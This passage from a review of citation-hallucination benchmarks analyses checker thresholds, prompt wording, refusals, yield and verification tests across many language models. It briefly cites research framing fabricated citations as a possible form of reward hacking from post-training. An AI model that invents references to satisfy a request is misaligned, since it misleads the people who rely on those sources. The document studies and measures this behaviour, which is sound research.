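| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
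| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 94.9% | 94.8% | 93.0% |

The first assumption is more plausible because it ties the number of mistakes to the number of chances to make them. It could still be wrong for a particular model, since a model that often recommends workshop papers, technical reports or books would have more real references wrongly rejected than one that sticks to famous conference papers. The sample cannot be used to check this for each model because it pooled all thirteen. DeepSeek produced only 2.4% of the rejected references, so a random sample of 400 would include about ten from DeepSeek.

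Comparing subjects raises the same difficulty. Averaged over the models, 80.2% of references on digital libraries were invalid, compared with 28.8% in computational linguistics. The models may know less about digital libraries, but DBLP may also cover that literature less well, because some of it is published outside computer science. Checking a sample of references from each field by hand would show how much of the gap comes from the databases.

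None of these corrections changes the order of the four models in the table, but they would matter more for a model that made fewer errors. If 1% of a model's references were invalid and the checker wrongly rejected 2% of the real ones, the measured error rate would be about 3%, and about two thirds of the references counted as invalid would be real.

Audits of published papers produce many false alarms, because nearly all the references they examine are real. Of the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier flagged in conference papers, 1,301 were real papers and another 490 were websites, code repositories or similar sources. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) applied the same 0.9 threshold to papers from computational linguistics conferences. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 5.45% of the 2,256 papers with one flagged reference and in all ten papers with nine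 or more. A parsing error or a missing record usually affects one reference in a paper, so many flags in the same paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication.

### How one threshold changes a ranking

In his headline rates, Naser counts any reference that scores below 80 points as hallucinated, including his probable matches, which score from 65 to 79. Most of these probable matches are real works, but they make up 58.3% of the references he counts as hallucinated.

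A genuine reference can fall in that range. For example, if a model gives the right authors and year but drops a four-word subtitle from a ten-word title, the title overlap is 0.6 and the score is 76.

Naser also reports how many references each model gets right with the cutoff at 65, and the last column of the table is calculated from these counts. Across all ten models, the lower cutoff reduces the hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

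| Model | Rate with cut at 80 (rank) | Rate with cut at 65 (rank) | Share of references scoring 65–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% (1) | 9.3% (1) | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% (2) | 17.8% (5) | 5.5% |
| deepseek-v3.1 | 28.9% (3) | 14.0% (3) | 14.9% |
| llama4-maverick | 33.5% (4) | 11.8% (2) | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% (5) | 16.7% (4) | 28.6% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 47.2% (6) | 23.8% (10) | 23.4% |
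| mistral-small-3 | 48.3% (7) | 18.1% (7) | 30.2% |
| haiku-3.5 | 48.8% (8) | 19.2% (8) | 29.6% |
| llama4-scout | 49.4% (9) | 18.0% (6) | 31.4% |
| haiku-4.5 | 56.8% (10) | 22.8% (9) | 34.0% |

GPT-5-mini comes first in both rankings, but its lead over llama4-maverick shrinks from 22 percentage points to 2.5. GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth, kimi-k2.5 drops from sixth to tenth, and llama4-scout rises from ninth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.758 (a value of 1 would mean the same order).

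Naser's commentary does not match these figures. GPT-5-nano leaves the top three and llama4-scout leaves the bottom two, though he calls both groups "invariant to threshold choice". Llama4-scout moves three places and llama4-maverick two, though he writes that no model except GPT-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 moves more than one. He also attributes kimi-k2.5's fall to an unusually large number of probable matches and mistral-small-3's steadiness to an unusually small number, but the counts show the reverse. Kimi-k2.5 falls because it has fewer probable matches than the models around it and so gains less from the lower cut.

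A cutoff of 65 is better for judging whether the cited works exist. In Naser's validation, GPT-4.1-mini judged 75 of 75 confirmed matches to be real, compared with 71 of 75 probable matches and 8 of 75 references with lower scores. Weighting these results by the size of each group gives an estimated 16.8% of all references that point to nothing real, which is close to the 17.4% from the cutoff of 65 and well below the headline rate. Naser describes his headline rates as conservative, which readers could take to mean that they are too low, but they overstate fabrication.

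The stricter cut is useful if the aim is to penalise distorted titles as well as inventions, but it then measures the rate of imperfect references. The validation also provides little information about individual models. GPT-5-nano contributed only 180 of the 16,939 probable matches, so a sample of 75 drawn in proportion would contain about one of them. That is too few to tell whether GPT-5-nano's probable matches are genuine as often as haiku-4.5's.

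The middle range also needs care when the references come from published papers. İlter's program classed 277 references as partial matches because their titles only partly agreed with the closest record. Eight of the thirteen fabricated references he found were in this group. Accepting the whole group would have missed those eight, while rejecting it would have flagged far more real references than fabricated ones. Someone has to check these references individually, or at least check a sample large enough to estimate how many are fabricated.

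### A language model as the checker

Checking every reference by hand is slow, so many researchers give part of the work to another language model. But the checker may share the errors of the models under test. Two models trained on the same web pages may both have learned the common wrong title of the AugMix paper, and one would then mark the other's mistake as correct.

Khajavi and colleagues guard against this by separating the search from the judgement. Their software first retrieves the closest record from the databases or the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with that record and scores their agreement from 0 to 10, so it does not have to know whether the paper exists. The system was less accurate with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role, mainly in telling small errors from acceptable differences in format. Its best result, 88.9%, comes from physics references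 into which GPT-4o-mini had introduced errors. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for GPT-5.4-mini, which judges references from live search results. None of the nine models they tested comes from OpenAI, which also helps, because a model might more readily accept references written in the style of its own vendor's models. Naser's choice of GPT-4.1-mini raises that concern, as three of his ten models are OpenAI's and two of them have the lowest rates. However, his headline figures come from the database scores, so the validation could not have lowered them. Neither study shows that this bias occurred, and a benchmark can reduce the risk by using a checker from a vendor whose models it doesn't test.

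Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed with 93% of the final verdicts in a random sample of 200. This is weak evidence that the checker accepts correct references, because only about 3% of the references in their test were correct in every field, so the sample probably contained about seven of them. If the checker had wrongly rejected half of those, agreement would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The same fault would badly distort the score of a stronger model, which would produce far more correct references.

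The results of a live search depend on when it is run. A paper that the search misses in April may appear in an index by June, and the rate of references judged nonexistent will then fall for the same list. A fabricated reference can also start to appear in search results once the paper that cites it is online. Sakai and colleagues therefore treated a work as nonexistent if the search found only the paper that cited it. A model that searches on its own may not apply this rule unless its instructions state it.

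### Making the verdicts checkable

The most useful remedy is to have people check a sample of each model's references, drawn separately from those the software accepted and those it rejected. The checkers should not know which model produced a reference or what the software decided, since knowing either could affect how hard they search.

Checking a sample of rejected references by hand is manageable. If people checked 200 of DeepSeek's and found that about 12% were real, as the first correction above implies, the margin of error on that share would be about 4.5 percentage points. Because only 14.2% of DeepSeek's references were rejected, the uncertainty in its overall rate would be about 0.6 points. Doing this for all thirteen models would take 2,600 checks. Xu and colleagues had sixteen research assistants review nearly as many flagged references from published papers, each at least twice,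 in about a month.

Researchers should publish the threshold and the score of every reference, so that readers can check whether a different threshold changes the ranking. It is better to choose the threshold on data that isn't used for the test. Xu and colleagues justified their threshold of 0.9 with the same references they then classified, whereas Khajavi and colleagues set their thresholds on 190 references and then, without changing them, tested the system on the other 792.

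Finally, a benchmark needs to save its search results with dates and mark any failed lookups. İlter's archive contains the database responses, the outcome for each reference and the reasons for his own verdicts. He prepared those verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them. But anyone who doubts a verdict can examine the evidence he had, even if the databases have changed since.

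## Asking models for references: prompts, refusals and denominators

Even a perfect checker can judge only the references a model returns, and those depend on the request. A model can answer largely from memory when asked for famous papers on a popular topic, but often cannot when asked for recent papers on a narrow one. A model may also return fewer references than the user wanted, or none, and an invalid rate does not count the missing ones.

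### Two large generation tests

Xu and colleagues asked thirteen models for references in forty fields of computer science, sending every request through the aggregator OpenRouter. Half of the requests had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. For each combination of model, field, list length and search setting, they asked for 120 references, as twelve lists of 10, six of 20 or four of 30. That makes 40 × 3 × 2 × 120 = 28,800 references per model.

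Models had to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. The prompt named a "representative paper" from the field, asked for "realistic and credible references" related to it, and ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists. A model could leave the DOI blank, but if it could identify only six suitable papers when ten were requested, it had no permitted way to report the shortfall and had to either invent the other four or break the instructions.

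Naser gave his ten models 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. He worded the request for each topic in two ways. The "seminal" wording asked for the most important and influential papers, and the other asked for the most significant recent advances, from 2020 to 2025. He sent each request three times. His standing instructions were to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers the model was confident exist, so a model confident of fewer than eight could not follow both.

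### Does asking for citations cause fabrication?

Naser also ran a control in which models explained the same topics without supplying references. His software found no citations in the 3,030 replies, and he concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". But he had told the models not to cite anything, in both the standing instructions and the question. The result therefore shows that models obey an instruction not to cite, but not what they do when a user simply asks a question.

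Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a better control. He put 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, and varied only the instructions. With no instruction about citations, 67.7% of the answers contained at least one. When the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share fell to 31.9%. The questions concerned particular papers and court cases, so they were more likely to draw citations than Naser's broad topics, but the result still shows that models cite without being told to.

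Nine of the twelve versions had been through post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When Naboulsi asked these nine for two or more citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length alone does not explain the rise. Part of the rise comes from the extra citations, because each one is another chance for a fabrication. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so these percentages are not comparable with those from tests where real papers exist.

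Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the usual fault was unsupported claims. A benchmark that counts only bad references would therefore show an improvement when the prompt stops requiring citations, even if the text is no more reliable.

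### Fields, topics and dates

In Xu and colleagues' test, the average share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% to 80.2% across fields. Database gaps may explain part of that spread, but individual models also varied widely between fields. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the miscellaneous category "other computer science". A librarian who chose Claude Sonnet 4 for its overall rate of 21.8% would have been badly misled, because 97.2% of its references in digital libraries were invalid.

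Naser found a narrower range, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. He attributes the difference to training data, since AI researchers post most of their work openly online while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

Fabrication rates also differ between topics within one discipline. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025, each with at least 20 citations. Two were on depression, which has an enormous literature, two on binge eating disorder, and two on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

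For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. Fabrication was higher in the digital treatments review for binge eating (46%, against 17% in the overview) but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24%, against 32%). Chance could easily produce such a reversal, because there was only one review of each kind per disorder. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review.

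The differences by date are larger. Of the references that Xu and colleagues' models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they can have seen few papers from 2025 in training. However, the year is part of the model's answer, and a model may favour recent years when it invents a paper. Researchers have to set the dates in the request to find out whether recent papers are harder to recall.

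Naser asked ten models for references using two wordings, one requesting recent papers and the other seminal ones. By his rule for what counts as hallucinated, 74.1% of references were hallucinated when he asked for recent papers and 55.0% when he asked for seminal ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put the same 144 questions to four models without search, under several sets of instructions. In the plain version, they asked for five references. In a second, they restricted the references to a window of recent years, typically five years ending in 2025. In a third, they asked for a literature survey organised by approach, with eight references. The table gives the share of references that their software could confirm exist.

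| Model | Plain request | Recent years only | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

These shares are somewhat too low because the software left many references unresolved, and a hand check of 35 of those found that four were real. The effect of the window is still clear. The models nearly always kept to the permitted years, so a user who checked only the dates would have noticed nothing wrong.

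The wording also affects comparisons between vendors. Claude Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 15 points on the plain request, by 10 with the date window and by 27 on the survey. Qwen beats LLaMA on the plain request but loses to it on the survey. Researchers make all three kinds of request, so none of these prompts is the correct one, and a benchmark that uses only one won't show how the gaps change with the wording.

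### An example paper in the prompt

xAI's Grok 4 Fast had an invalid rate of 100% in artificial intelligence, one of the most heavily documented fields in the test. When Xu and colleagues looked at the output, they found that the model had made most of these references by recombining the example papers in the prompt. The 100% therefore measures how Grok handled the examples, and it is poor evidence of what the model knows about the field.

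Leaving the field out would lower Grok's overall rate by only about half a point, from 80.0% to 79.5%. But the same behavior may have affected other fields. In hardware architecture, 99.2% of Grok's references were invalid, compared with 8.6% of DeepSeek's. Xu and colleagues describe a manual check only for artificial intelligence, so the cause of the hardware result is unknown.

An example reference in the prompt can also make a model look better than it is. Xu and colleagues list the valid reference that the models gave most often in each field. In information theory it is Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", as one would expect. In networking it is "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm", which the models gave 138 times in response to 572 requests and which makes up about 6% of the valid references in that field.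 The models are unlikely to have recalled such a specialised paper so often. It was probably the example in the prompt, which the models copied into their lists and the checker passed each time.

A benchmark can avoid both problems by giving a topic without an example. If it needs an example to define the topic, it should use several different ones and exclude them from the count.

### References requested and references returned

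An invalid rate has the number of returned references as its denominator. Yield uses the number requested, and the two are connected:

yield = (references returned ÷ references requested) × (1 − invalid rate)

Xu and colleagues do not report yield, but their results contain everything needed to calculate it.

| Model | Returned, of 28,800 | Invalid rate (rank) | Yield (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 27,973 | 14.2% (1) | 83.3% (1) |
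| GLM-4.5 | 27,835 | 21.3% (2) | 76.1% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28,800 | 21.8% (3) | 78.2% (2) |
| Qwen3-Max | 28,546 | 23.5% (4) | 75.8% (4) |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 24,955 | 41.9% (5) | 50.4% (6) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27,925 | 45.8% (6) | 52.5% (5) |
| GPT-5 | 28,366 | 50.9% (7) | 48.3% (7) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27,102 | 59.5% (8) | 38.1% (8) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 27,332 | 71.9% (9) | 26.7% (9) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B ("Seed") | 11,090 | 78.6% (10) | 8.2% (12) |
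| Grok-4-Fast | 28,627 | 80.0% (11) | 19.9% (10) |
| Phi-4 | 27,164 | 87.5% (12) | 11.8% (11) |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 16,094 | 94.9% (13) | 2.8% (13) |

GLM-4.5 has a lower invalid rate than Claude Sonnet 4, 21.25% against 21.84%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude returned every reference requested and GLM did not, so a user would have received more valid references from Claude. For the same reason, Kimi and Llama switch order when ranked by the number of valid references instead of the invalid rate.

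The largest change concerns ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which Xu and colleagues call Seed. More than half of its replies were not valid JSON, and Xu and colleagues excluded these from the invalid rate. On that measure Seed is slightly better than Grok, although Grok supplied more than twice as many valid references. The 49% of Seed's replies that were valid JSON contained only 39% of the references requested, which suggests that its longer lists were more often invalid JSON.

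An unreadable reply differs from a refusal because a person could still pick titles out of a list with a missing bracket, even if a script can't. If Seed's unreadable replies were as accurate as its others, its yield for a human reader would be about 21%. The 8% figure applies to someone who feeds the output straight into software.

The denominator also depends on whether repeated references are counted once or every time they appear. Xu and colleagues sent the same request several times, and valid titles recurred far more than invalid ones. For DeepSeek, they calculated that about 42% of valid references had distinct titles within a set of repeated requests, compared with 77% of invalid ones. Counting each title once would raise DeepSeek's invalid rate from 14% to roughly 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 22% to roughly 35%. The lower rates apply to a single request, and the higher ones to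 a list merged from many requests.

### The puzzle in Naser's overall rate

Naser's rates for recent and seminal requests are 74.1% and 55.0%, yet his overall rate is 41.7%. Any average of the first two would lie between them, so the overall rate must include other references with a much lower rate. Naser does not explain the difference. These references likely come from another task in his study, in which the models chose the best five papers from a list of candidates, because copying a title from a list is far easier than recalling one.

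The counts fit this explanation. Naser reports 15,150 responses, or 1,515 per model. Each model's total includes 606 responses to requests for recalled references (101 topics, two wordings, three repetitions) and 303 for the control, leaving 606 for the selection task. With eight references per recall request and five per selection, a model would return 7,878 references. GPT-4o-mini returned 7,824 and mistral-small-3 returned 7,976. If 65% of the recalled references (midway between the two framing rates) and none of the selected ones were hallucinated, the overall rate would be about 40%.

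This could undermine the best result in the study. GPT-5-mini ranks first, with a hallucination rate of 11.4%, but it returned only 3,555 references. If it selected five from each of 606 lists, those would account for 3,030, leaving 525 from requests that called for at least 4,848. Its rate would then mostly measure how well it copies from the lists. If every copied reference counted as real, the 406 hallucinated ones would be 77% of those it recalled.

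The true split must be different, because the same calculation leaves GPT-5-nano with 263 recalled references, but Naser counted 767 of its references as hallucinated. GPT-5-nano must have made fewer selections than expected, or some of its selections must have failed the check. Naser suggests that the two GPT-5 models may cite only when confident, but empty or misread replies would also produce low totals. Until someone separates the tasks in his published dataset, the 11.4% is not good evidence that GPT-5-mini recalls references better than its rivals.

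### When a model declines

The most recent large generation test allows for refusals. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. They ran the test in April and July 2026 through APIs without web search. The newest of the 26 models came out in May 2026, so the results cover no model from the second half of the year.

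Each response falls into one of four classes: verifiable reference, partial match, fabricated reference or refusal. A verifiable reference has the title of a real paper and a DOI or PubMed number that leads to it. A partial match has a real title but no working identifier for that paper. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026.

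Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of requests. Of the responses that supplied a reference, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, fabricated 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3% of requests, so its rate among answered requests was at most 13.4%. Opus 4.8 therefore had a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5 across all responses, but a higher one when refusals are excluded.

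Opus 4.8 also supplied far fewer real papers than Sonnet 4.5. Refusals and fabrications account for 62.3% of its responses, so at most 37.7% named a real paper, even counting partial matches. For Sonnet 4.5 the share was at least 84%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a fabricated reference does. If a real paper earns one point and a fabricated one loses *c* points, Opus 4.8 scores higher only when *c* exceeds about 17. An author who checks every reference would set *c* well below that and choose Sonnet, while someone whose list goes unchecked into a legal or medical document might set it higher.

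Models that find real papers about equally often can differ greatly in how accurately they cite them. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6%, 76.6% and 75.8% of responses, respectively. Every detail that Topaz and colleagues checked was correct in 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses, 48.1% of GPT-5.5's and only 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

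Smaller shortfalls also matter. In Linardon and colleagues' study, the narrow review on body dysmorphic disorder had a lower fabrication rate than the general review, but it contained only 17 references when the prompt had asked for at least 20. Thirteen of the 17 were real, compared with 21 of the 31 in the general review.

A benchmark can handle all of these cases by assigning every requested reference to exactly one class: valid, invalid, declined, missing or unreadable. Readers can then calculate the invalid rate, the yield and the refusal rate. The benchmark should report its prompt with these figures because the wording can affect them. Xu and colleagues' ban on apologies and empty lists makes a low refusal rate almost certain, and Naser's instruction to cite only papers the model is confident exist encourages shorter lists.

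The refusal rate alone does not show whether a model declines at the right times. One way to test this is with questions that have no correct citation, like Naboulsi's, because the best response is always to decline. Another is to resend the requests a model declined, with an instruction to answer. If Opus 4.8 then fabricated far more than 21.3% of its references, it would have been declining requests where it was more likely to fabricate. A share close to 21.3% would mean it had been withholding real papers as often as it supplied them elsewhere.

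## Asking models to check references

A model that invents references when asked for them might still be useful for checking someone else's list. Checking is in some ways easier, because a model with a search tool can look up one work at a time and doesn't have to produce a set number of references. In a verification test, researchers give a model references whose status they already know and ask it which are sound.

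### How researchers build the tests

Researchers can easily collect correct references from bibliographic databases or published papers. To get incorrect ones, they either gather fabricated references from authors' manuscripts or alter real references.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built two sets of references for *CiteAudit*. For the first, they took official records from open bibliographic repositories and left 3,586 unchanged. They made 2,500 bad references by altering the title in 1,000 cases, the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. Some altered titles swap one technical term for another, while others are entirely made up but on the same topic. For the second set, they collected references from papers and preprints, and at least two of the team checked each one by hand. This set has 2,889 sound references and 467 bad ones.

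Khajavi and colleagues built the physics benchmark for their checker, CiteCheck, entirely from existing references. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini make small changes to 300 and rewrite 326 as papers that don't exist. For the rewrites, the model had to blend terms from two subfields and include a made-up name. One result was "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method".

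Li and colleagues sort references into real, potential and hallucinated. They wrote altered references for all three classes and collected 957 fabricated references from papers that conference chairs had rejected for containing them.

| Test set | Sound | Bad | Origin of the bad references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, altered | 3,586 | 2,500 | Real records, altered |
| Shi and colleagues, natural | 2,889 | 467 | Papers and preprints |
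| Khajavi and colleagues | 356 | 626 | Real references, altered |
| Li and colleagues, altered | 1,023 | 1,156, plus 271 "potential" | Real records, altered |
| Li and colleagues, natural | 0 | 957 | Rejected conference papers |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 | 50 | Published conference papers |

### Recall, precision and rare fabrications

Three measures describe a checker's performance. Recall on valid items is the share of sound references that it accepts. Recall on invalid items is the share of bad references that it rejects. Precision is the share of its rejections that really are bad. Precision depends on the list as well as the checker. If *p* is the share of references that are bad,

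precision = *p* × recall on invalid ÷ [*p* × recall on invalid + (1 − *p*) × (1 − recall on valid)]

Suppose a checker has 95% recall on both fabricated and sound references, and 1% of the references in a collection are fabricated. Out of 10,000 references, 100 are fabricated, and the checker catches 95 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 sound ones (5%). Only 95 of its 590 rejections are correct, a precision of about 16%.

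| Share fabricated | Fabrications caught, per 10,000 references | Sound references rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The same checker could therefore help an author check references that a model recalled from memory, but be nearly useless to a publisher screening every submission. Xu and colleagues found that about one in 3,000 references in published conference papers was invalid. At that rate, this checker would reject nearly 160 valid references for every invalid one it caught.

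Most verification tests contain far more bad references than real papers do, because a realistic share would leave too few to measure recall. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered citations in half of the 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs in their benchmark, LePhantomCite. Newer models did better than older ones, and GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the bad citations when it could search for evidence. But its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same citations, its precision was about 41%, even though roughly a quarter of the citations were bad.

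### Altered references and natural ones

Shi and colleagues ran the same checkers on both of their sets. The recalls below come from their counts of right and wrong verdicts.

| Checker | Altered set: sound accepted | Altered set: bad rejected | Natural set: sound accepted | Natural set: bad rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 91.4% | 52.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.8% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 75.2% |
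| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 82.6% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 72.4% |
| Shi and colleagues' own system | 96.2% | 97.1% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.2 accepted all 3,586 sound references in the altered set but rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 in the natural set. It fell from second to seventh of eight checkers in overall accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to fourth. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent. Their statistical evidence is that GPTZero caught 72.4% of the bad references in each set. That comparison covers only one tool and leaves out the sound references. GPTZero rejected 17% of those in the altered set and 47% in the natural set.

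The sound references probably explain much of the change for GPT-5.2 and GPTZero. Those in the altered set are clean official records, while those in the natural set come from manuscripts and have the usual abbreviations and missing details. A test with only clean records will make such checkers look safer than they are. Claude's result is harder to explain, because Claude rejected 94% of the clean records and only 26% of the messier ones. The two runs may have differed in ways the published results don't show. Shi and colleagues found that models used through their web interfaces did not reliably search, even when told to.

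Accuracy alone is misleading on the natural set, because a program that accepted every reference would be right 86% of the time, more often than every checker except Shi and colleagues' own. Their system looks for a reference first among those it has already verified, then on the web, and finally in scholarly sources, and a language model compares the reference with whatever the system finds. On the natural set, its recall is close to 95% for both good and bad references, and its precision in flagging bad ones is 75%. If only 1% of the references were bad, the same recalls would give a precision of about 16%.

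Natural and altered fabrications also differ in how many details are wrong. Each bad reference in Li and colleagues' altered set has a single error. Their software, CiteTracer, found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in the natural fabrications it caught. A reference with one wrong detail is harder to spot, so an altered set can make bad references too hard to identify and sound ones too easy.

The choice of errors can also favour one vendor. On the altered set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted similar shares of sound references (93.6% and 92.8%), but GPT-5.5 rejected 96.7% of bad ones and Claude rejected 86.9%. Most of that gap comes from titles and author lists. Claude correctly diagnosed 99.5% of altered identifiers but only 54.5% of altered author lists, compared with 88.9% of author lists for GPT-5.5. The two models would have scored almost the same on a set with more wrong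 identifiers and fewer wrong authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 46.3% of the bad references.

Natural sets have their own bias, because they contain only fabrications that someone has already noticed. CiteTracer labelled 97.1% of the chairs' 957 references as hallucinated, but it might do worse on fabrications the chairs missed. The set also has no sound references, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms.

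### Checking with and without search

In April 2026, Khajavi and colleagues asked three models to classify the physics references as exact, slightly wrong or fabricated. They ran each model with and without web search, and also tried adding 27 worked examples to the prompt.

| Checker | Accuracy without search | With search | With search and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
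| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 73.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Khajavi and colleagues' own system | – | 88.9% | – |

A model that called every reference exact would score about 36%, so even without search the models could tell many bad references from good ones. Search helped all three, but Gemini gained more than GPT-5.4. It trailed by nine points without search and led by five with it, so which vendor scores higher can depend on the search setting.

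Khajavi and colleagues' system detected complete rewrites better than small changes, with F1 scores of 98.3% and 81.7%. The rewrites may be unusually easy because each was supposed to include an invented name such as "HelioTrace". A search for such a name finds nothing, whereas a natural fabrication often consists entirely of familiar terms.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. An arXiv number encodes the month in which a paper was posted, and one of the original references dates a paper to 2009 when its number corresponds to October 2001. In another case, GPT-4o-mini changed a date from 2009 to 2008 to introduce an error, but the paper was posted in April 2008. If the 356 unchanged references contain similar mistakes, a model that correctly flags one loses a mark.

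Models can also check their own output. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a tool that tests whether a web link works and whether the Internet Archive has ever saved the page. The models answered 435 expert-written questions and could replace any link that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the check, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool does not check whether the page matches the reference, so a working link to the wrong paper would pass.

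### A test in which models scored below chance

Xu and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that language models "cannot reliably verify citations". They gave each of their thirteen models 100 references from their audit of conference papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, one at a time, with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on through API settings. Mean accuracy was 38%, below the about 50% expected from random guessing.

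| Model (2024 and 2025 versions) | Valid accepted, of 50 | Invalid rejected, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 | 50 | 56% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 19 | 29 | 48% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B ("Seed") | 31 | 16 | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 12 | 29 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 28 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 16 | 19 | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20 | 12 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 15 | 27% |
| Mean of all thirteen | 15.6 | 22.5 | 38% |

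The original table labels its third column "Invalid Precision", but the figures are recall on invalid references. The difference matters for ERNIE, which rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. Its precision was 53%, not 100%, and would be about 1% in a collection where 1% of references were fabricated.

A model that knew nothing about the references would average 50% on this test, even if it rejected everything. To score well below that, it has to reject valid references more often than invalid ones. If every reply was readable, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 38 valid references and only 15 invalid ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it right 73% of the time. Nine of the thirteen models scored 40% or less, and random guessing would score that low only about 3% of the time. Ignorance doesn't explain this pattern, so the test itself needs checking before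 anyone draws conclusions about the models' ability.

One possible cause is a mismatch between the prompt and the labels. The prompt required models to accept a reference only if "the combination of title, authors, year, and venue is accurate". Xu and colleagues' software, CiteVerifier, compares only titles, and people examined the other details only for references it had flagged. If the valid references came from those CiteVerifier had passed automatically, some could have a wrong year or author, and a model that rejected them would be following its instructions. But the models rejected 34 of the 50 valid references on average, and so many are unlikely to have had such errors. The mismatch also cannot explain why the models accepted invalid references, since a reference with a wrong title should fail the stricter rule too.

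The 50 valid references may also have been unusually hard to find. Xu and colleagues do not state how they chose them, but they describe the answers as "manually verified", which fits the 1,301 references that CiteVerifier had flagged and their assistants later found by hand. A multistep search had already missed these works, so a model searching the web could easily miss them too and call them fabricated.

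The invalid references could have misled models into accepting them, because all of them had got past authors and reviewers. Some also appear in other papers' reference lists, as the wrong title of the AugMix paper does, so a search might seem to confirm them. Only 136 of the 739 invalid references in the audit were faulty references to real works, so a random 50 would include about nine. The models accepted 27 on average, so most of those must have been references that nobody could trace. A difficult pool is the most plausible explanation because it could account for models both accepting invalid references and rejecting valid ones, but without the list of items this is a guess.

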